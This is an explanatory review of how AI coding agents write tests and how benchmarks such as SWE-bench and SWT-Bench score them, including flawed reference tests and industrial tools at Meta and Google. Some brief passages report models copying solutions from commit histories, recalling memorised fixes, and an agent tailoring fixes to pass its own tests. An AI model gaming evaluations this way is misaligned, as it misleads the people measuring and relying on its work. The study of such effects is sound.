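| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1,054,000 | 560,000 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 1,062,000 | 735,000 |

With the original prompt, GPT-5.2 used 27.5 calls per resolved issue, Gemini 54, Kimi 74 and DeepSeek 77. With the altered prompt, Kimi used 50.

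By this measure, Kimi is almost twice as efficient when it writes fewer tests. But the original prompt resolved 13 more of the 500 issues, using about 164 million more input tokens overall. If testing caused that difference, each additional resolved issue took 12.6 million tokens, about 12 times the average. A team with many easy issues waiting would do better to use the tokens on those, but the extra testing might be worthwhile for a team that needs a particular bug fixed.

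Validation efficiency is harder to calculate from such records because they show only whether each test passed or failed, not whether that verdict was correct. Checking the verdicts would require saving the intermediate versions of the code and running the reference tests on each one.

Records also show wasted test runs. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, found that in 50% to 83% of tasks, depending on the agent and model, the agent reran the same tests without having changed the code. These reruns accounted for up to 5.4% of the cost. In one Django task, Claude Code launched a test module incorrectly in the same way eight times and got the same error each time. Other agents repeated a test because its output had been cut off or because they were stuck.

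Hu and colleagues then wrote seven general rules for the agents, such as rerunning tests only when the code has changed or there is new evidence to collect. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in mini-SWE-agent, the rules cut the cost per resolved issue on Verified from about $0.88 to $0.51, and the resolve rate changed by no more than a point. The rules also covered rereading files and rewriting near-identical scripts, so better testing habits account for only part of the saving. For Claude Code, whose built-in instructions already discourage creating unnecessary files, the saving was about 12%. That instruction is also a reason not to compare test-file counts between scaffolds.

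Agents use a larger share of their token budget on verification when the task is bigger. In *LoLBench* (2026), agents carry out long proposals for changes to large software systems. Verification accounted for 23.5% of new input tokens (those not reused from a cache) during first attempts and 36.6% when agents were repairing their work.

### Telling an agent which technique to use

Chen and colleagues varied whether agents wrote test files, while Dan Luu varied the kind of testing in *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (2026). The task was to implement Zstandard from its published standard, as in the comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra. Here Sol, running in Codex without internet access, wrote the program in Rust.

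The 26 prompt conditions differed only in a short addition. Some named a way of testing, such as test-driven development, mutation testing or fuzzing (running a program on many random inputs). Others named a testing library or a tool for mathematical proof. One had no extra instruction, and another added only "Make no mistakes". Luu also tried four skills, longer sets of instructions an agent can open when needed. Each condition had 80 runs at medium effort and 80 at a higher setting, and the score was the share of runs that passed every hidden test.

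No condition clearly stood out, and the prompt with no extra instruction scored well above average. In most conditions, agents wrote the ordinary tests they would have written anyway and used the named technique superficially:

- With fuzzing, most of the random data was invalid. Only 10 of 160 runs generated random inputs with a valid structure, and half of those found real bugs.
- Differential testing compares independent implementations on the same input. No run wrote two full implementations, and agents that wrote part of the program twice tended to repeat the same mistake.
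- With mutation testing, agents rarely did any real mutation testing.
- With proof tools, agents mostly proved simple facts about parts of the program that were unlikely to contain bugs.

Agents told to use test-driven development wrote twice as many tests. In 67 of 160 runs they had a failing test before any substantial code, which never happened without the instruction. Even so, they scored below average. Zstandard can split data into four streams, and these agents often tested that feature with four identical streams, which can't reveal whether the program has mixed them up. Adding more tests of that kind takes extra work but gives little more protection against bugs.

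A skill that Luu wrote in a couple of minutes scored highest. In it, Luu told agents to list likely mistakes before writing code and to choose inputs for which a correct program and an incorrect one would give different results. Agents mostly ignored the skill's advice to recheck risky parts from a fresh start, so the score is little evidence of whether that advice helps.

The ranking is too noisy to be used for choosing between techniques. At Sol's pass rate of about 63% at medium effort, 80 runs give a 95% interval of about 11 points either way. If all 30 prompts and skills worked equally well, the best and worst would still typically score more than 20 points apart. "Make no mistakes" scored slightly higher than no instruction, though Luu found no difference in what the agents did.

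One skill's score was misleading even after 160 runs. Agents given the skill did nearly as well as agents given no instruction, but in 16 of their runs they opened the skill late or never, and all 16 runs were perfect. The runs it did influence scored below average. Luu's observations of what agents did are therefore more reliable than the ranking. Agents also used the techniques poorly in a second task, which was to implement the email protocol IMAP and had 40 runs per condition.

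Other evidence on test-driven development is mixed. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites one skill that raised the pass rate from 21.4% to 28.6% on 14 tasks and another that lowered it from 80% to 70% on ten, a difference of one task in each case. In *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), two agents using the same model built 20 web applications, and every test-driven strategy beat the plain version on average. The system organised the whole process around tests and had a model in a testing role give the developer feedback, a much stronger intervention than adding a sentence to the prompt.

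Implementing Zstandard from scratch is also very different from resolving an issue. An issue describes one fault in a program that mostly works, and the project usually has tests that the agent can run. An agent that starts from scratch has no working program or existing tests, and it has to get many interacting features right. Luu had used 34 hidden tests when comparing programming languages on the same task, and under all-or-nothing scoring a single missed case fails the run. Good testing should therefore matter more than it does for a small repair. But agents given no extra instruction also wrote tests, so the experiment can't show how they would have done without any.

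## What test-writing scores add to issue-resolution scores

An agent that tests its fix carefully can have the same resolve rate as one that recalls the answer from training data. A second benchmark that scores test writing is worth running if it adds information to the resolve rate, either because agents reproduce different issues from the ones they fix, or because models that are equally good at repair differ in how well they write tests.

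### Whether agents fix the issues they can reproduce

Mündler and colleagues compared the two abilities in 2024, using SWE-agent with GPT-4 on the 276 issues of SWT-Bench Lite. The agent wrote a successful test for 44 issues and fixed 50, and 7 issues were in both groups. If success at one task had nothing to do with success at the other, the expected overlap would be:

44 × 50 ÷ 276 ≈ 8

The agent fixed 16% of the issues it had reproduced and 19% of the others. It both reproduced and fixed seven issues, and an overlap at least that large would occur by chance 73% of the time. GPT-4 answering a single prompt gave a similar result. It wrote successful tests for 26 issues and fixed 16, with one issue in common, compared with 1.5 expected by chance.

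This is surprising, because a clear report of a simple bug should make both tasks easier. Mündler and colleagues conclude that the tasks are distinct and differ in difficulty. For GPT-4, though, many failures had little to do with understanding the bug. Test writing failed on every issue in five repositories and repair failed on every issue in three, but only two repositories were in both groups. Flask's reference tests are extremely long, for example, and all the tests the agent wrote for pylint already passed on the old code. Obstacles like these affect only one of the tasks, so they can hide a link between the two.

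Newer results do show a link between writing a correct test for an issue and fixing it. In Tan and colleagues' experiments with OpenHands and GPT-5-mini, the agent fixed about 72% of the issues for which it had written a fail-to-pass test in a separate run, and 40% of those for which its test was wrong. The odds of a fix were almost four times as high when the test was correct. The 2024 figures are compatible with odds at most about twice as high, so the small sample in 2024 doesn't explain the whole difference. The most likely explanation is that the newer model has fewer problems with patch formats and test set-up, and a larger share of its remaining failures come from misreading the issue, which harms both the fix and the test.

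Even so, neither result is a good substitute for the other. Those percentages imply that the agent succeeded at one task and failed at the other on roughly a third of the issues. Some of that mismatch is luck, because when Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 twice on the same 500 repair tasks with different prompts, the runs disagreed on 11% of them. But a third is large enough to suggest that the tasks also require somewhat different skills.

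### Models with similar resolve rates

Models can also rank differently on the two tasks. In 2024, SWE-agent resolved 23.0% of SWE-bench Lite with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 18.0% with GPT-4, according to leaderboard figures collected in *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). On SWT-Bench Lite, GPT-4 had the higher success rate, at 15.9% compared with 12.3% for Claude. Either of these gaps could be due to chance. Claude's tests ran more of the changed code, but Claude produced a usable patch for only 67.8% of the issues, compared with 87.3% for GPT-4.

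By 2026, the differences were much larger. The table lists repair scores from Vals AI and two test-writing results: the share of issues reproduced in SWEPatchTest, and the mutation score in TestSuiteBench, where agents write tests from a specification.

| Model | Resolve rate, SWE-bench Verified | Issues reproduced, SWEPatchTest | Mutation score, TestSuiteBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 68.2% | 55.5% |
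| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 59.3% | 37.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 93.4% | 33.1% | |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.8% | | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.0% | | 37.9% |

Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 differ by less than four points in repair but by 35 points in reproducing issues. Someone choosing a model to write tests would learn very little from the repair scores.

However, much of the spread comes from difficulty. Scores on SWE-bench Verified are close to the maximum, while SWEPatchTest uses harder issues and leaves out the easiest ones. A harder repair benchmark would probably separate these models too. The change in order is better evidence that test writing is a different ability. GPT-5.6 Sol is 16 points ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash in repair, yet the two have almost the same mutation score. But Vals AI ran every model in this table in the same small scaffold, while TestSuiteBench ran each model in its own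 company's scaffold, so the scaffolds could explain some of the change in order.

The OpenHands Index avoids that problem by running SWE-bench Verified and SWT-Bench in one scaffold. Michelini and Neubig reported that models scored similarly on issue resolution, but Claude clearly led in test writing. Test-writing scores therefore showed differences between models that resolve rates no longer showed.

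### Generated tests that corrected the leaderboard

Generated tests can also show that a resolve rate is wrong, because the reference tests may miss a fault. Yu and colleagues built UTBoost to find such cases.

UTBoost shows GPT-4o the issue, the developers' tests and an outline of the repository. The model chooses up to three files where new tests might belong, then the relevant functions, and then the lines. From the code around those lines, it writes 61 versions of the additional tests, most of them at high randomness settings for variety. UTBoost runs these on the reference fix and on every agent's fix that had passed the original tests. A correct fix should give the same results as the reference fix, so UTBoost flags any difference as suspicious. Two of the researchers then examined the tests and fixes to decide whether the original tests had been too weak.

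One issue in seaborn, a plotting library, is a request to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in its inputs, x and y. The developers' test has missing values in both inputs. An agent from IBM wrote a fix that deletes the missing values from x and y separately and raises an error if the lengths no longer match. The fix passes the developers' test but fails a generated test with a missing value only in x.

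UTBoost found 36 tasks with insufficient tests, 23 in SWE-bench Lite and 26 in SWE-bench Verified (some are in both). Human reviewers had already screened the 26 Verified tasks. Among the accepted fixes for the tasks with insufficient tests, 170 of 599 on the Lite leaderboard and 92 of 584 on the Verified leaderboard were wrong.

Generated tests exposed 262 of the 345 wrongly accepted fixes that the paper reports. The other 83, nearly all of them on Verified, were found after Yu and colleagues repaired the program SWE-bench uses to read test results from a text log. The original program often misread the results. In one Django task, a test's entry ran over two lines, and the program recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. The repair changed the list of required tests for more than half of the tasks.

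The corrections changed the rank of 18 of the 44 entries on the Lite leaderboard (40.9%) and 11 of the 45 on Verified (24.4%). On average, an entry lost only about four fixes, which is 1.3 percentage points on Lite and 0.8 on Verified, but many scores were so close that small corrections reordered them. On Verified, Amazon's agent had led by 55.0% to 54.2%, and after the correction it tied for first place at 53.6%.

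These are also minimum figures, because UTBoost can examine a task only if some agent has passed it, and it finds a wrong fix only if one of its tests exposes the fault. It does not check for correct fixes that the reference tests reject.

### What accepted fixes do differently

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, found a higher error rate in a smaller set of 877 accepted fixes, which three agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their pull request, so a fix can be accepted even if it breaks something tested in another file. Before using any generated tests, the researchers ran all the developers' test files, and 68 of the 877 fixes (7.8%) failed.

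One of the three agents was a version of OpenHands that UTBoost had also examined. UTBoost's corrections removed 6 of the agent's 265 accepted fixes, while running the developers' other tests removed 19. A benchmark's maintainers should run the tests they already have before adding new ones.

Wang and colleagues then looked for faults that no developer's test catches. Their tool, PatchDiff, prompts GPT-4o-mini with the reference fix and the agent's fix to write a test that passes on one and fails on the other. It traces which functions lead to the changed code, so that the model tests something the fixes can affect. It runs each test 20 times on both versions and discards the unstable ones.

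PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the accepted fixes. On a subset of 133 fixes, it found differences for 56, while CoverUp, the coverage-guided tool, found none. CoverUp wrote tests for only 40 of the 133, partly because it had trouble with project environments, so the comparison is weak evidence against guiding test generation by coverage. Still, that approach aims to run more code and does not specifically target inputs on which two fixes behave differently.

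A fix that behaves differently from the developers' may still be acceptable, so the researchers inspected a sample of 77:

| Judgement | Fixes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 | 28.6% |
| Correct | 4 | 5.2% |
| Impossible to decide | 51 | 66.2% |

One of the wrong fixes was for a bug in the mathematics library SymPy, which rejected valid points in a certain mode because its check for imaginary coordinates wrongly flagged them. The agent turned the check off in that mode, so SymPy also accepted points with imaginary coordinates. The reference fix repaired the check.

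From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of accepted fixes are wrong, which inflates the three agents' resolve rates by about six points. If every undecided fix were also wrong, the share would be about 31%. The true share could be anywhere in that range because issues often don't specify what the code should do. In one case from matplotlib, another plotting library, users could not save a figure to a file. With the agent's fix, a reloaded figure has no canvas, the object that displays it, while the reference fix keeps the canvas accessible. The issue doesn't specify what should happen to the canvas, so there is no basis for calling either behaviour wrong.

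### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. Its reasons were that the tests reject correct fixes and that models have seen the answers in training.

The first reason comes from its audit of 138 difficult problems. In 35.5% of them, the tests were too narrow, requiring an implementation detail that a correct fix need not share, such as the function name `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, checking behaviour that the description doesn't mention. For example, one SymPy pull request fixed three faults in the function `nthroot_mod`. The task describes only one of them, but its tests check all three.

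Evidence for the second reason comes from GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description does not specify. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced the exact pattern that the reference fix uses to check usernames.

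Later scores show that models can pass many of the flawed tasks. The audit found about 82 of them, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed them all could score at most about 84%. Vals AI lists 17 results above that level. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones. Epoch AI's lower estimate, that roughly 5% to 10% of tasks are invalid, still amounts to 25 to 50 tasks. Models may have recalled the missing details or guessed them from conventions in the surrounding code. The resolve rate is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish memory from skill.

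OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then retracted the advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken too. *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, in The Decoder, reports that the research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. OpenAI attributes the broken tasks to mismatches between the description, the fix and the tests. These arise because developers write issues and pull requests for one another, often during a long discussion, and write tests to check one particular change.

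### Which flaws carry over to test writing

SWT-Bench and TDD-Bench Verified take their issues from the same source as the issue-resolution benchmarks, so their scores may share some of the same flaws. Whether a flaw carries over depends on which part of the task it affects. Ahmed and Shinnar note that models perform fairly consistently across the two test-writing benchmarks, but this is weak evidence that the scores are reliable, because both benchmarks score tests against the same developers' fixes.

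Flawed reference tests in issue-resolution benchmarks mostly do not affect test-writing scores. SWT-Bench's success rate depends on how the agent's own tests behave before and after the reference fix. In the `nthroot_mod` task, a repair agent fails if it fixes only the fault in the description. A test writer needs to check only that fault, and the test will pass on the reference fix. The changed lines also include code for the other two faults, so the test may score lower on change coverage, but not on success rate. Nearly all the flaws in OpenAI's audit were narrow or wide tests, so a test-writing benchmark avoids much of the first complaint.

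Ambiguous issues also affect test-writing scores, and can affect them more than issue-resolution scores. In the matplotlib case, an agent might decide that a reloaded figure should have no canvas. A fix based on that reading passed the reference tests, which don't check the canvas. But a test containing `assert figure.canvas is None` would fail on the reference fix, and SWT-Bench would reject the whole submission.

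The study by Wang and colleagues gives some idea of how often this could happen. If their sample is representative, about a fifth of accepted fixes differ from the reference fix in a way that the issue doesn't settle. The share of valid tests that SWT-Bench rejects for this reason is far lower, because PatchDiff searched for differences that an ordinary test may never touch. Filippelli and colleagues classified 435 failed tests, and 19% had an "incorrect assertion" or the wrong output format. That figure is a rough upper limit, since it assumes that all of those tests expected another acceptable behaviour. The true share for the tools they studied is probably much lower, but it could be higher for a stronger model that makes fewer mechanical mistakes.

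SWEPatchTest runs each generated test on many correct fixes, which reduces the dependence on one reference fix. However, it uses the official tests to decide which fixes are correct, and most of its issues come from SWE-bench Pro. When an official test is too strict, a good fix counts as wrong, and a generated test that accepts the fix loses marks. Flaws in the official tests therefore affect the scores, a problem that SWT-Bench avoids. Judging tests by a single fix also gives full credit to tests that are too lax.

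Contamination also affects test-writing scores, though perhaps less than it affects issue-resolution scores. A repair agent that recalls the reference fix has the complete answer, while a test writer that recalls it still has to write a working test. In the 2024 experiments by Mündler and colleagues, seeing the reference fix helped GPT-4 write tests only slightly, and no more than seeing an incorrect fix did. A current agent would probably gain more, because it could apply the recalled fix and run its test on the result. A model that recalls the reference tests could submit them. SWT-Bench's contamination check was too small to determine how much contamination affects scores.

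Testing agents on fresh issues would give a better answer. In 2025, *SWE-bench Goes Live!* reported that agents that resolved over 60% of SWE-bench Verified resolved at most 19.25% of a set of recent issues. Contamination can't explain the whole difference, because engineers had screened the Verified tasks for clarity. But within the new benchmark, the best agent also did better on projects that SWE-bench uses (22.96%) than on others (18.89%), even though the others are much smaller. That gap could be due to chance, or models could know the SWE-bench projects unusually well. Researchers could make the same comparison for test writing without collecting new issues, since scoring a test requires only the issue, the old code and a known fix.

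## Test generation in use at software companies

A company can try generated tests on private code that public models are unlikely to have memorised, and can see what its engineers do with the results. Meta and Google have published detailed accounts by the teams that built the tools.

### TestGen-LLM and its filters

Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta*, describe TestGen-LLM, a tool that adds tests to test classes engineers have already written. It works on Kotlin, a language used for Android apps. The tool shows a model an existing test class, usually with the code it tests, and asks for more tests. Each new test then has to get through a chain of filters:

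1. It builds, meaning that it compiles with the rest of the app.
2. It passes the first time it runs.
3. It passes on every one of five runs, which removes flaky tests.
4. It covers at least one line that the existing tests miss.

In a trial on 86 components of Instagram, 75% of the test classes gained at least one new test that built, 57% gained one that also passed reliably, and 25% gained one that also added coverage. These figures are shares of test classes, although the paper's abstract presents them as shares of individual tests, and the model had many attempts at each class. In later use, about 4% of individual attempts (1,321 of 32,531) passed all the filters.

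Like most regression-test tools, TestGen-LLM discards a test that fails on the current code, because the failure is more likely to come from a wrong assertion than from a bug in the code. Its filters don't check whether a test contains an assertion. One generated test added coverage by running a method that no other test had run, but it had a "TODO" comment in place of an assertion, and the engineer who reviewed it rejected it.

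Meta used TestGen-LLM at three "test-a-thons" in late 2023, events at which engineers concentrate on testing. Engineers accepted 196 of the 339 tests it submitted, or 58%. The published acceptance rate of 73% appears to leave out 72 tests that nobody reviewed or that Meta withdrew. Most tests added little coverage. At the first event, the median test covered 2.5 new lines, though one happened to cover 1,326.

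### ACH: starting from a kind of fault

Meta's next system, ACH, starts from a worry instead of a coverage report. Meta's *LLMs Are the Key to Mutation Testing and Better Compliance* (2025) gives the example of a message reaching people it wasn't meant for. As *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* describes it, ACH works as follows:

1. Someone describes the kind of fault in words. In Meta's trial the concern was privacy, and the descriptions came from past bugs.
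2. A model receives a class, its tests and a past bug, and writes a version of the class with a similar bug in each method.
3. A program keeps this mutant only if it builds and all the existing tests pass on it, so the fault is one that they would miss.
4. A program and a second model call discard mutants that behave just like the original.
5. The model writes tests, and ACH keeps those that pass on the original and fail on the mutant.
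6. ACH sends each test to an engineer as an ordinary proposed change, with the mutant as an example of what the test catches.

Meta ran this on seven of its platforms between late October and December 2024:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Classes | 10,795 |
| Mutants generated | 31,677 |
| Mutants that built and passed the existing tests | 9,095 |
| Mutants judged not to be equivalent | 4,660 |
| Tests that killed a mutant | 571 |

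Equivalent mutants were a smaller problem than usual. The model often added a comment describing a bug without changing any code, and these comments led the model judging equivalence to make mistakes. In a hand-checked sample of 381 mutants, the judging model alone found only 47% of the equivalent ones. Adding an ordinary program that first stripped the added comments and removed exact copies raised this to 96%. The remaining equivalent mutants waste computing time but not engineers' time, because ACH shows engineers only mutants that a test has killed.

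Of the 571 generated tests, including those that engineers did not accept, 277 (49%) added no line coverage, so TestGen-LLM's last filter would have discarded them. Yet each of the 277 caught a fault that every existing test missed. Meta also ran TestGen-LLM's tests on the same mutants and estimates that they killed 2.4%, compared with 15% for ACH. This comparison favours ACH because its tests were generated to target those mutants.

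### What engineers accept

At two test-a-thons, engineers from WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed 191 tests generated by ACH and accepted 140 (73%). The acceptance rate was 90% at Messenger and only about 55% at WhatsApp. Meta's researchers suspect the two teams have different standards, but they had also screened the first half of the Messenger tests by hand.

The reviewers judged only 36% of the tests to be possibly or definitely related to privacy, so they accepted many that were unrelated to the fault ACH was meant to guard against. Their comments suggest that they liked tests that covered non-trivial code or an awkward special case.

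*Industrial Practice of LLM-Based Test Case Carving and Assertion Generation (Experience Paper)* by You, Dong and colleagues (2026) describes NL2Test, a test-generation system in use at a large internet company (two of the researchers work at ByteDance). An engineer gives it a short scenario, such as adding a hashtag to one's favourites and then finding it on one's profile, and a recording of the network traffic as someone carries out the scenario. NL2Test picks out the relevant requests, replaces recorded values such as the hashtag's ID with ones read at run time, and writes assertions from the expected outcome in the scenario. Over nine months, engineers adopted 2,730 of its 3,196 tests (85%).

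Engineers are much less willing to accept generated fixes. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) reports on a Meta agent that repairs code after a test fails:

| Tool | What engineers judged | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Test | 3,196 tests for scenarios they had supplied | 2,730 | 85% |
| ACH | 191 tests | 140 | 73% |
| TestGen-LLM | 267 tests | 196 | 73% |
| Meta's repair agent | 1,285 fixes | 405 | 32% |

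These rates depend as much on what people are deciding as on the tool. An engineer who uses NL2Test has asked for that particular test. Accepting a mediocre regression test carries little risk if it passes, because unlike a fix, it does not change the product. People at a test-a-thon have also set time aside to add tests. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of the field, recommends that companies report separately how many tests they generate, review, revise, run and adopt.

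When a company accepts a regression test, the test hasn't yet detected a bug. To find out how often these tests later do, the company would have to track them for months and work out which failures came from real bugs and which from deliberate changes to the code.

### Tests written to catch a bug before it is merged

Meta's newest system tries to detect bugs directly by writing a test that passes on the code before a proposed change and fails on the code after it. Suppose the ticket machine's code is correct and a programmer, while tidying it up, proposes a version with `age <= 6`. The test `fare(6) == 3` passes on the old code and fails on the new, which exposes the bug before it affects passengers. But if the bus company has decided to let six-year-olds ride free, the same failure is a false alarm.

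In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of writing catching tests, both on code changes that a separate model had flagged as risky. The simpler method treats the proposed change as a mutant and looks for a test that passes on the old code but fails on the new code. In the other method, a model infers the purpose of the change from its code, title and summary, and lists what could go wrong. The method then plants those faults in the old code, writes tests that catch them, and runs the tests on the real change.

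Becker and colleagues compared both with tests written in ignorance of the change. A candidate catch is any test that passes before the change and fails after it:

| How Meta generated the tests | Tests | Candidate catches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing tests left over from ACH's normal use | 13,001 | 29 | 0.2% |
| ACH, on the old code | 754 | 6 | 0.8% |
| TestGen-LLM, on the old code | 1,440 | 14 | 1.0% |
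| TestGen-LLM without its coverage filter | 4,499 | 89 | 2.0% |
| Treating the change as a mutant | 1,621 | 41 | 2.5% |
| Inferring the purpose and risks of the change | 811 | 52 | 6.4% |

Together, the two methods that look at the change produce candidate catches about four times as often as ACH and the standard TestGen-LLM, but only about twice as often as TestGen-LLM without its coverage filter. InfoQ's *Meta Reports 4x Higher Bug Detection with Just-in-Time Testing* (2026) takes its headline from the larger figure, but that figure compares candidate catches, and almost all of those are false alarms.

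Two kinds of filter screen out the false alarms. The first is a set of rules drawn from 600 candidates that engineers had reviewed by hand. For example, a failure is probably a false alarm if the test requires a method to be called a certain number of times, but any change in behaviour is suspicious if the programmer only meant to reorganise the code. The second is a panel of language models that rate how likely each failure is to be a bug. Discarding the lowest-rated candidates cut human review by about 70%. The panel was right about more than 98% of the candidates it dismissed, but Becker and colleagues point out that calling every candidate a false alarm would also have scored very well.

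From mid-September to the end of October 2025, the team sent 41 of the candidates to the engineers concerned. The messages described the change in behaviour, for instance that an expression used to be true and is now false, and asked whether the engineer expected it. They didn't include test code.

Of the 41, eight were real problems and 33 were false alarms. The researchers concluded that four of the eight would have caused serious failures. This is better evidence than an acceptance rate, because the engineers responsible for the code confirmed each problem. The sample is small, so the 95% interval for the share of real problems runs from about 10% to 34%. People had chosen which candidates to send, so a fully automatic version could do worse. Nobody knows how many bugs in the flagged changes the tests missed.

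Engineers said that dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes at most, which makes four false alarms for every real problem easier to tolerate. In the trial, engineers had to answer all 41 messages, although Meta (2026) promises in its public description of the method that the tests need human review only when they have caught a bug. The tests do need little maintenance, as Meta says, because they never enter the codebase.

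### Google's BRT Agent

*Agentic Bug Reproduction for Effective Automated Program Repair at Google* (Cheng, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) studies tests that reproduce reported bugs. It uses 80 bugs in seven programming languages, all reported and fixed by Google's developers since June 2024. Its BRT Agent (for "bug reproduction test") uses one Gemini model to search the code, run tests and choose the next step. A second Gemini model, fine-tuned on Google's own code, writes the edits.

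They compared the agent with LIBRO, which samples many tests from a prompt without an agent's loop. Both had several tries at each bug, 20 for the agent and 50 for LIBRO:

| Bugs with at least one such test | LIBRO | BRT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| A test that fails on the buggy code | 41% | 85% |
| A fail-to-pass test | 10% | 28% |

LIBRO's tests often didn't build, and it had no way to repair them. The agent's 28% is still generous, because it counts a bug as a success if just one of 20 tries works. The agent also started with the files that the real fix changed, which somebody would normally have to find. For about two thirds of the bugs where the agent wrote a failing test, none of its tests was fail-to-pass.

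The fine-tuned model's training data ended before anyone had reported these bugs, so contamination is less of a concern than on SWT-Bench. However, the data is private, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. Cheng and colleagues, who built the agent, also adapted LIBRO to Google's systems. They report that each adaptation improved LIBRO's results, but nobody else can check whether it would have done better with a different set-up.

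Cheng and colleagues then gave the tests to Passerine, Google's repair agent, for the 23 bugs with a fail-to-pass test. Passerine fixed 17 of them with the test and 13 without it. With the test, it fixed six bugs it had otherwise missed and missed two it had otherwise fixed. If the tests made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 29% of the time. The net gain was only four fixes out of 80 bugs. Cheng and colleagues call the result an upper bound because they had used the real fix to pick out the tests that worked.

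Their experiment on choosing between finished fixes is closer to real use. They ran all the failing tests, right or wrong, on Passerine's 20 candidate fixes for a bug and ranked the fixes by the share of tests they passed. The top-ranked fix was correct in 70% of cases. This presumably covers only bugs with at least one correct candidate, since it can't be the rate for all 80 bugs. According to *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (2025), Passerine produced a fix that passed the developers' tests for only 25.6% of human-reported bugs, even with 20 attempts.

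Cheng and colleagues report in their later work on co-generation that Google engineers who review Passerine's fixes strongly prefer a fix that comes with a reproduction test, because it gives them more confidence. That confidence can be misplaced, because the agent sometimes tailors a fix to its own test, and the fix then fails the developers' test.
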